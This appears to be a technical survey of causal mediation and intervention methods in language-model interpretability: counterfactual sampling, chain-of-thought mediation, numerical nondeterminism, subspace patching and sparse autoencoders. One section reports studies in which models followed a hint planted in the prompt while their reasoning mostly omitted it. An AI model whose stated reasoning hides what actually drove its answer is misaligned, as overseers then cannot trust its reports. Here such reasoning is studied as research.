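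Chatzi and colleagues also separated the direct effect of sex on income from the total effect. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct generate census records for 114 fictional people, with sex near the beginning and occupation and income near the end. To measure the total effect, they changed the person's sex and regenerated everything after it. For the direct effect, they kept all the other attributes before income unchanged. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen had they been men. This pattern was not visible in the original records, where the median income was the same for both sexes. The number of people whose incomes would have changed depends on the coupling, but the average changes in income do not.

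*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) starts from a finished text when the random numbers used to sample it are unknown. For each token, the algorithm draws Gumbel numbers from their distribution given that the token was sampled. It then runs an altered version of the model with those numbers. These steps are Pearl's abduction, action and prediction, and here the abduction does require inference.

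Ravfogel and colleagues used MEMIT, a method for editing facts in a model's weights, to change the Louvre's location in GPT2-XL from Paris to Rome. They then generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. Of these versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. In one, the museum's founding date also changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. MEMIT also changed continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences by about 10–15%, measured by edit distance.

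With shared Gumbel numbers, an unedited model would reproduce the original text exactly, so any difference shows that the edit altered the probabilities, but its size depends on both the edit and the coupling. Chatzi and colleagues run their own Gumbel sampler, so they can calculate what it would have generated. For a text from an unknown sampler, a claim about what the sampler would have generated rests on an assumption that nobody can test from the text. Some applications avoid this issue because they use the noise only as a tool. For example, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to control how closely generated student writing resembles a reference text.

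### Reasoning text as a mediator

Many language models generate a chain of thought, which is a stretch of reasoning, before they give an answer. If a hint in the prompt changes the answer, a researcher may want to know how much of the effect passes through this text. The mediator M is then the whole reasoning text, and the potential values for a fixed pair of prompts are

M(x') = f_M(x', U_M)

Y(x, m) = f_Y(x, m, U_Y)

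where U_M stands for the random numbers that choose the reasoning tokens and U_Y for those that choose the answer. Neither value is a constant any more. But if the sampler draws fresh, independent numbers at every step, U_M and U_Y are independent, and so are M(x') and Y(x, m). Cross-world independence is therefore true by design. The programmer has built the independent-error model that epidemiologists can only assume.

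The average nested counterfactual for one pair of prompts is

E[Y(x, M(x'))] = Σ_m E[Y(x, m)] P(M(x') = m)

The sum runs over far too many texts to compute, but a researcher can estimate it:

1. Sample many reasoning texts from the donor prompt x'.
2. Paste each one after the receiving prompt x.
3. Read the probability of the answer, or sample an answer with new random numbers.
4. Average the results.

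How donor runs are paired with receiving runs makes no difference here, so the randomised interventional effect equals the natural one. The pasted text carries only words, and the network recomputes its internal vectors for them with x in its context. Any influence of the prompt on how the network processes the reasoning therefore counts as a direct effect.

### What breaks the independence

The independence fails if one random number affects both the reasoning and the answer. Suppose that, under either prompt, the reasoning reaches a certain conclusion when the random number u is below 0.5, and the answer repeats this conclusion only when a second random number is also below 0.5. If the two numbers are independent, the answer states the conclusion in 25% of runs. But suppose the researcher resets the generator to the same seed before the reasoning and again before the answer. If each decision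 uses the first number after the reset, the two numbers are identical, and the answer states the conclusion in 50% of runs.

Using the same seed for the donor and receiving prompts is harmless as long as the answer is sampled with separate random numbers from the reasoning. The shared seed links M(x) to M(x'), and Y(x, m) to Y(x', m), but it doesn't link the mediator to the outcome. A problem arises when the reasoning and the answer share randomness. A service that randomly assigns each conversation to one of two model versions creates the same problem, because the version influences both the reasoning and the answer. Averaging over different prompts also creates it, since the prompt background is then a common cause.

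Coupling can also affect averages when the mediator is only one step of the reasoning. Suppose a model first picks one of two methods, L, with equal probability whatever the prompt. A later step, M, names a method, and the answer is correct only if M matches L. L comes after the treatment and confounds the relationship between M and the answer. If the researcher pastes in M from an independent donor run, it matches L half the time, so average accuracy is 0.5. If both runs use the same random numbers to pick the method, L(x) always equals L(x') and average accuracy is 1. Both values are correct for their respective couplings, so a study that patches single steps should state which coupling it used.

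Positivity depends on the sampler's settings. Basic sampling gives every token some probability, so any reasoning text could follow any prompt. Many samplers instead keep only the k most likely tokens (top-k) or the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p (top-p). Suppose the probabilities of A, B and C are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under x and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) under x'. With k = 2, the sampler can choose A or B under x and A or C under x'. A donor text that starts with C never occurs under x, so ordinary runs under x give no information about the answers it would lead to. Longer texts are more likely to be excluded. If each donor token had an independent 1% chance of being one the sampler drops under the receiving prompt, only about 4 in 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens could occur under that prompt.

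The experiment still works, as in a deterministic network, because the researcher can paste in text that the sampler would never have generated. Ravfogel and colleagues treat truncation as a deterministic part of the forward pass, so their method for generating counterfactual text still applies. Chatzi and colleagues point out that truncation removes the guarantee of counterfactual stability, although in practice their counterfactual texts remained closer to the originals.

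### Experiments on reasoning text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used mediation analysis to examine hints that a model's reasoning never mentions. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from three datasets, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to each question. The hinted answer always differed from the one the model had given without the hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases. Earlier studies would classify all those cases as unfaithful, meaning that the reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

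They then measured two effects on the probability of the hinted answer:

- Direct effect: add the hint to the prompt but keep the reasoning generated without it.
- Indirect effect: leave the hint out of the prompt but paste in the reasoning generated with it.

They estimate the pure indirect effect. With the professor hint, the 95% confidence intervals for this effect excluded zero for every model and dataset, so reasoning that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its influence. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect on two of the datasets for gemma-3-4b-it, while the indirect effect was larger on two for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These comparisons leave out the interaction between prompt and reasoning, which they count in neither effect.

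The results also depend on correctly identifying reasoning that omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model for this and report that it had 36% precision and 31% recall. They repeated two of their other tests on texts that did not contain the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Both the reasoning and the answers in the main tests came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. This makes M(x) a constant, so each effect is exact but applies to only one reasoning text per prompt. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it. A greedy text can therefore misrepresent what the model usually generates. *Thought Branches* (2025) makes this its main argument and recommends resampling the text after a given point. In its decision-making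 tasks, hand-written edits to the reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with continuations the model generated itself.

Several studies from 2026 set the reasoning to a value the experimenter chose, so the effects they measure are closer to controlled effects than to natural ones. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models and counted how often an expected element appeared in the answer. It drew 100 samples per model for each of 50 queries in each condition, 45,000 in all, which keeps the standard error for one query to at most 5 percentage points. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses structured intermediate text, from which a fixed rule computes the correct decision. It edits the text and checks whether the model's decision changes to match, because a decision that agrees with the unedited text might have come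 straight from the prompt.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Researchers sometimes evaluate reasoning only on questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. They gave models arithmetic problems made up of linked operations, intervened on the reasoning, and used a program to compute the answer that should follow. Let A be 1 if the model's answer changed as it should after the intervention, and C be 1 if its original answer was correct. The average of A among correct answers exceeds its average over all answers by

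Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

For example, suppose 80% of the original answers are correct, and A averages 0.9 among these and 0.6 among the others. The overall average is 0.84, so keeping only the correct answers raises the average by 6 percentage points. In a run of 1,000 problems on the language model GLM-5.3, Pan and Pan found a gap of 7.4 points. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of this gap, and the rest remains unexplained. The gap was positive in all four model deployments they tested.

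Keeping only correct answers can also undo the independence that fresh random numbers provide. Suppose an answer is correct if the reasoning is sound or if the sampler makes a lucky choice at the end. Soundness and luck are independent over all runs, but every correct answer with unsound reasoning must have had a lucky choice, so the mediator and U_Y are dependent among correct answers. Pan and Pan describe a similar mechanism involving shortcuts to the answer, but their detector found no shortcut use in the main experiments, so the measured gap is not evidence for that mechanism. They recommend using every response when the correct result of the intervention is known, as it is for arithmetic.

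### Rounding and batches

Even greedy decoding can give different texts for the same prompt because of rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The sum (256 + 1) + 1 therefore comes to 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 both times, but 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258. Addition is thus non-associative, meaning that the result depends on how the terms are grouped. A transformer adds up long lists of products to compute each activation, and the hardware can split these sums in different ways.

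In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published a blog post on why the order varies. They attributed the variation mainly to changes in batch size. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, whose size depends on the load. *Defeating Nondeterminism In LLM Inference* (Berkowitz) explains that the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, change how they compute when the batch size changes, so identical prompts can produce slightly different logits. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processing, but according to the blog post, quoted in Willison (2025), a typical forward pass contains no operation whose order depends on which processor core finishes first.

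If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different prefix. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software company's account of the lab's work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All the runs matched with batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of the sums the same at any batch size.

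The differences can also affect test scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) examined greedy decoding in bfloat16 with different GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. These are the largest differences, and they build up over long reasoning texts. A logit from a single forward pass does not go through this divergence.

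As of 2026, nondeterminism can be reduced or eliminated, but the methods have drawbacks. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* proposes LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but computes in 32 to reduce rounding error without doubling the memory for weights. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems with custom kernels that produce bitwise-identical outputs, but notes that a different GPU model, driver or library version can still change the numbers. Most earlier work, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) observes, compared final outputs or overall reproducibility and paid less attention to token probabilities, which many patching studies measure.

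### Interference between prompts

Causal inference normally assumes no interference, meaning that one unit's outcome does not depend on how other units are treated. A vaccine trial violates this assumption if vaccinating one person protects another. Batching violates it too, because the output for one prompt can depend on the number and length of the other prompts in its batch, though usually not on their content.

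If a researcher runs "The manager" without a patch in a batch of 8 and with a patch in a batch of 64, the difference between the outputs includes the effect of batch size as well as the effect of the patch. If the donor and receiving runs share a batch whose size varies between repetitions, batch size also affects both the mediator M(x') and the outcome Y(x, m). Cross-world independence then fails even for a single pair of prompts, although the dependence may be too small to matter.

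Both problems disappear if the researcher fixes the batch size, prompt lengths, hardware and software, provided that the kernels always add in the same order under those conditions. Rounding errors remain, but they are the same on every run. The network therefore computes a slightly different function from its mathematical description, and patching gives the exact effects for the function it computes.

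### Patching a run into itself

When researchers cannot fix everything, they can measure how large an effect must be to stand out from numerical noise:

1. Run the receiving prompt and store the activation.
2. Run the same prompt again and overwrite the activation with its stored value.
3. Subtract the output of an ordinary run.
4. Repeat over many prompts, and vary the batch size in the same way as in the real experiment.

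The true effect of this patch is zero, so any difference is an error. The spread of the differences gives a noise floor, and smaller effects on a single pair of prompts are not meaningful. Without the fourth step, the test could give exactly zero even though the real experiment, with its changing batches, is noisy. Running the test again at higher precision helps distinguish this noise from bugs in the patching code, because rounding errors should shrink and most bugs will not.

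Storing logits in bfloat16 also limits precision, because a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. The average pure indirect effect of head L5H5 in GPT-2 small was 0.020, much smaller than one step.

To test sampled reasoning, the researcher instead pastes in reasoning from a separate run on the *same* prompt and samples a new answer. If the reasoning and the answer use independent random numbers, the average outcome should match the average for ordinary runs to within sampling error. In the example with the reset seed, ordinary runs with fresh random numbers would state the conclusion 25% of the time and runs with pasted reasoning 50% of the time, which would reveal the mistake.

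## What changes when the mediator is a learned subspace?

An attention head is part of a network's architecture, but a direction in activation space becomes a mediator only when a researcher or an optimiser selects it. For a fixed pair of inputs and a fixed direction, cross-world independence and both independence conditions in sequential ignorability still hold trivially, and a patched run still computes one exact number. That number is harder to interpret because the mediator's value no longer determines what the later layers receive, and because the search for a direction can itself produce a large effect.

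### Distributed alignment search

Researchers look for directions because a single neuron often contributes to several concepts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search. The paper illustrates the idea with a small network that answers "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input vector by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" when the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8.

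Suppose the receiving input is (0, 1) and the donor is (1, 1). Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should change the answer to "true". The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) on the receiving input and (0.60, 1.28) on the donor. Copying the first hidden value from the donor gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer remains "false". But if the researcher undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate and rotates again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true". The network represents the first input separately, along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron.

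In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the method learns it:

1. Propose a simple algorithm with a variable that the network might represent, and choose an activation and a number of dimensions, k.
2. For many pairs of inputs, use the algorithm to work out the answer if the variable had its donor value and everything else stayed the same.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the activation space, and let the first k rotated coordinates stand for the variable.
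4. For each pair, rotate both activations, copy the k coordinates from the donor to the receiving activation, rotate back and finish the run.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the outputs move towards the answers from step 2. The network's weights stay the same.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to use. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs whose answer matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues tested a network that determines whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. In the best setting, the learned subspaces reached 100% accuracy, compared with 60% for a search over groups of neurons in the same layer.

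For a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, the patched activation is

h(x) + [v·h(x') − v·h(x)] v

where h(x) is the receiving activation and h(x') the donor's. The mediator is the projection M(x) = v·h(x), and the patch replaces it with M(x'). The part of h(x) perpendicular to v, called the complement, keeps its receiving value.

### A part with a larger effect than the whole

Suppose the receiving activation is (1, 0), the donor activation is (−1, 0), and the output is the second coordinate. The researcher patches the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The receiving projection is 1/√2 and the donor's is −1/√2, so the patch adds −√2 times v, which is (−1, −1). The patched activation is (0, −1).

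| What comes from the donor | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| the whole vector | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The patch changes the output even though replacing the whole vector does not. Only the second coordinate affects the output, and it is the same for both inputs. But the direction v combines both coordinates, so the patch turns the inputs' difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second.

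The mediation arithmetic is correct here. If all of the input's influence passes through this vector, the total effect is 0, the natural indirect effect through v is 0 − (−1) = 1, and the natural direct effect is −1. Denoising also gives 1, so the interaction is zero, and comparing the two directions of patching would reveal nothing unusual. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the network normally uses v to compute its output.

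### One mediator value, several edits

Consistency, the requirement that a mediator value have the same effect however it comes about, holds for whole activations. But many different vectors have the same projection. In the example, the projection is proportional to the sum of the two coordinates, which is −1 for the donor. An edit can give the receiving activation (1, 0) the same sum in several ways:

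| What the edit keeps | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| the difference between the coordinates | (0, −1) | −1 |
| the second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the first coordinate | (1, −2) | −2 |

Y(x, m) is therefore undefined until the researcher specifies what the edit leaves unchanged. Distributed alignment search uses the first rule, because editing a coordinate in its rotated basis leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. A version that allows any invertible matrix instead of a rotation could use any of the three. Overwriting the projection with its own value changes nothing under any of these rules, so patching a run into itself does not reveal which rule is in use.

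Spirtes and Scheines discussed the same problem in 2004, calling it ambiguous manipulation. In their example, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind rises.

A researcher can make the counterfactual definite again by including the editing rule in the intervention. Geiger and colleagues call their intervention "soft" because the receiving input still partly determines the edited activation. The researcher then measures the effect of one particular edit, and another edit that sets the same value may have a different effect. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this choice to the wider question of which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm.

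### The complement as a confounder

The treatment also affects the complement, K, which may in turn affect the outcome. Because earlier layers compute both K and the mediator, the two usually vary together across prompts. In an analysis of ordinary runs, K can therefore be a mediator–outcome confounder that the treatment affects.

Suppose the treatment A is a feature of the prompt, W is a fair random bit from the prompt background, and

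M(1) = K(1) = W

M(0) = K(0) = 0

Y = K

The mediator M has no effect on the output, so the true indirect effect is zero on every prompt. Patching M shows this because it leaves K unchanged. But in ordinary runs with A = 1, the output is always 0 when M is 0, so the mediation formula gives 0 for E[Y(1, M(0))]. Since the average of Y(1) is 0.5, the formula wrongly attributes the feature's whole effect to the mediator direction.

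The treatment changes K, so adding K to the covariates C is not a valid correction. The formula for randomised interventional effects can accommodate such a variable, but here it would need the average output when A = 1, K = 1 and M = 0, and ordinary runs never produce that combination.

The same problem arises when the mediator is a whole attention head, because information can bypass the head through the residual stream. If the mediator is a direction, some of the information that bypasses it is in the same activation that the researcher is editing.

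### The dispute over an interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that the geometry of the example with v occurs in real language models. They studied GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the unrepeated name, and looked for a feature that represents whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. Earlier research had found attention heads that write this information into the residual stream and later heads that read it. The multi-layer perceptron in layer 8 lies between them and seemed to contribute little.

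This perceptron has 3,072 hidden units, but its output has only 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore don't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues call such directions disconnected, like the first coordinate in the example. They call a direction dormant if it could change the output but the activation along it hardly differs between the prompts, like the second coordinate.

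They trained one direction in the perceptron and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how far the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name fell, as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the repeated name.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
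|---|---|---|
| whole perceptron activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues defined the disconnected part of the direction as the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot read. Removing it made little difference, whereas removing the disconnected part of the perceptron's direction eliminated most of the effect. They concluded that the perceptron's direction activates a pathway that is normally inactive. After replacing the perceptron's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which suggests that the effect does not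 depend on anything the perceptron has learned.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main pattern, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the perceptron. They interpreted the 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, given that the model gets more than 90% of the original sentences right. They also pointed out that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

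Wu and colleagues' main objection is that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. They use a toy network from the original paper, whose hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and whose output is twice the second value plus the third. The third unit carries the signal. But if they split that unit's direction into a disconnected part and the rest, patching only the rest has 20% of the effect of patching the whole direction. With x = 1 and a donor value of 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

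This result depends on leaving the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length, as Wu and colleagues did. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Rescaling removes the objection, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the objection stronger. The rescaled patch gives the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the whole effect. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also keeps its whole effect after rescaling, because its connected part points the same way. The test cannot distinguish the two directions here because the toy network has only one output. This is little evidence about GPT-2, where the connected part can point in many directions.

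The two groups agree on most of the measurements but disagree about what to call them. Wu and colleagues regard the effect as a fact about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues admit that the perceptron might contain two meaningful subspaces that cancel each other, but they consider this unlikely, partly because the same thing happens with random weights. The 46.7% and −8% figures are both correct, but they measure the effects of different edits. The −8% figure better reflects what this perceptron contributes on these prompts, because it includes everything in the activation that changes with the order of the names.

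### The direction depends on its training

An optimiser fits the direction to a set of prompts, starting from a random point. The training prompts and the random seed are therefore new exogenous variables, and cross-world independence can fail even for one pair of inputs.

In the example, training might return v or −v, which describe the same line. The donor's projection is −1/√2 along v and 1/√2 along −v. The direction also determines the effect of setting the projection to a given number, so over repeated training runs it is a common cause of M(x') and Y(x, m). If the donor's projection and the edit use the same direction, the output is always −1. If they use directions from independent training runs, half the edits change nothing, and the average output is −0.5. Conditioning on the trained direction restores the independence of M(x') and Y(x, m), so the researcher should fix a direction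 first and then measure its effect.

That measurement needs new prompts, because training optimised the direction for its effect on the training prompts. Geiger and colleagues reported the best of three seeds on training data, so their results may overstate accuracy on new inputs. Makelov and colleagues tested their name-task directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. In their factual recall experiment, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that a direction trained and tested on one pair may show only that the optimiser can make the model return the donor's answer.

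Fresh prompts remove overfitting, but not every artefact of the search. The direction v in the example would have the same effect on every new pair of the same form. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask why learned subspaces often have larger effects than whole activations. They prove that when effects are approximately linear, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example, the two parts contribute −1 and 1. If effects were additive in the perceptron of GPT-2 small, everything outside the learned direction would contribute about −55%.

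Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. Distributed alignment search usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the output shifts further towards the donor's answer. At the last activation before the output, replacing the whole vector gives exactly the total effect. Directions trained there with cross-entropy had effects 2.0 to 4.8 times as large in six small models on a film review task. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the total effect, the resulting effects came close to the total effect across fourteen models. They recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place.

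Lin and Liu list "optimization validity" among the usually unstated assumptions, meaning that the search finds real structure rather than a statistical artefact. One check is to run the search on untrained networks, as Geiger and colleagues did with randomly initialised networks whose accuracy was at chance. The search failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

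### Unrestricted maps

Restricting the search to rotations limits what it can do. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this limit by allowing any invertible map between activations and the variables of an algorithm. They prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, such maps can match any network to any algorithm. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations and, roughly, that for each possible output, some activation produces it.

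These assumptions help explain the result. If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation, compute whatever the algorithm requires, and output an activation that produces the desired answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the network.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice:

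- On the task with two pairs of objects, non-linear maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in randomly initialised networks.
- On the task of choosing the unrepeated name, they reached 100% in randomly initialised language models.
- They also aligned the name task with the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which cannot solve it.

As the language models' training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy, so a map's complexity may still be informative. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow to gain accuracy.

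Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the trivial result, but it requires assuming that the network stores the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. It reports no known example, as of 2025, of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The lack of known examples gives some support to linear methods, although researchers who mainly use these methods are unlikely to find exceptions.

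### Activations that never occur

Positivity already fails when the mediator is a whole attention head, but the head does produce the patched activation on the donor input. A subspace patch can create an activation that no input produces. In the example, the network produces (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but never the patched activation (0, −1).

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that some combination of coordinates from different natural activations falls outside the set of natural activations unless that set is a box aligned with the axes. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc at a distance of r√2 from the origin. They also measured how far edited activations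 move from natural ones for Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and patches that add the average difference between two classes. All three produced distributions that differed from the natural one by more than natural samples differed from each other.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the later layers ignore the direction in which an activation has moved, the output is the same as for a natural activation. Other departures switch on units that are inactive in ordinary runs. In a small circuit that Grant and colleagues constructed, a positive score means class A. The two natural class A activations score 0.25 and 0.5, and both class B activations score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes raises the class B scores to 0.5 and 0.25, so the circuit now classifies both as A. But the 0.5 comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural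 activation.

An edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the circuit with a context value and a third class, C. The edited activation is classified as C once the context value exceeds 0.75, but no natural activation is classified as C when the context value is below 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss this difference.

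Grant and colleagues add a penalty during training to keep edited activations closer to natural ones. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of all the variables, and penalise the edited activation's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of Boundless DAS. On synthetic data, the divergence was 0.032 after training on behaviour alone and 0.007 after training on a version of the penalty alone, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. Directions with less divergence also transferred better to new classes, but this was shown only on synthetic tasks. Grant and colleagues caution that a small divergence does not rule out hidden pathways.

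The computed effect of an unnatural edit is still exact, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary runs because later layers may process the edited activation differently from any natural one.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and a decoder, which adds up one direction per active feature to rebuild the activation. Like a projection, a feature's value does not determine the edit, and the other features belong to the complement. The rebuilt activation also differs from the original by a reconstruction error.

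Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.9, 0.1). If the researcher replaces the activation with this reconstruction, the output in the earlier example rises from 0 to 0.1 before any feature is edited. Patching a run into itself would reveal this consistency failure. The researcher can avoid it by adding the reconstruction error, (0.1, −0.1), back after the edit. The error then becomes part of the complement, and because it can vary with the treatment and affect the outcome, it may confound an analysis of ordinary runs.

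The features also depend on how the researcher trained the autoencoder. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. Joshi and colleagues point out that interpretable features are not necessarily unique. An exact effect for one feature is therefore specific to one autoencoder and editing rule, and another autoencoder trained on the same network may have no corresponding feature.
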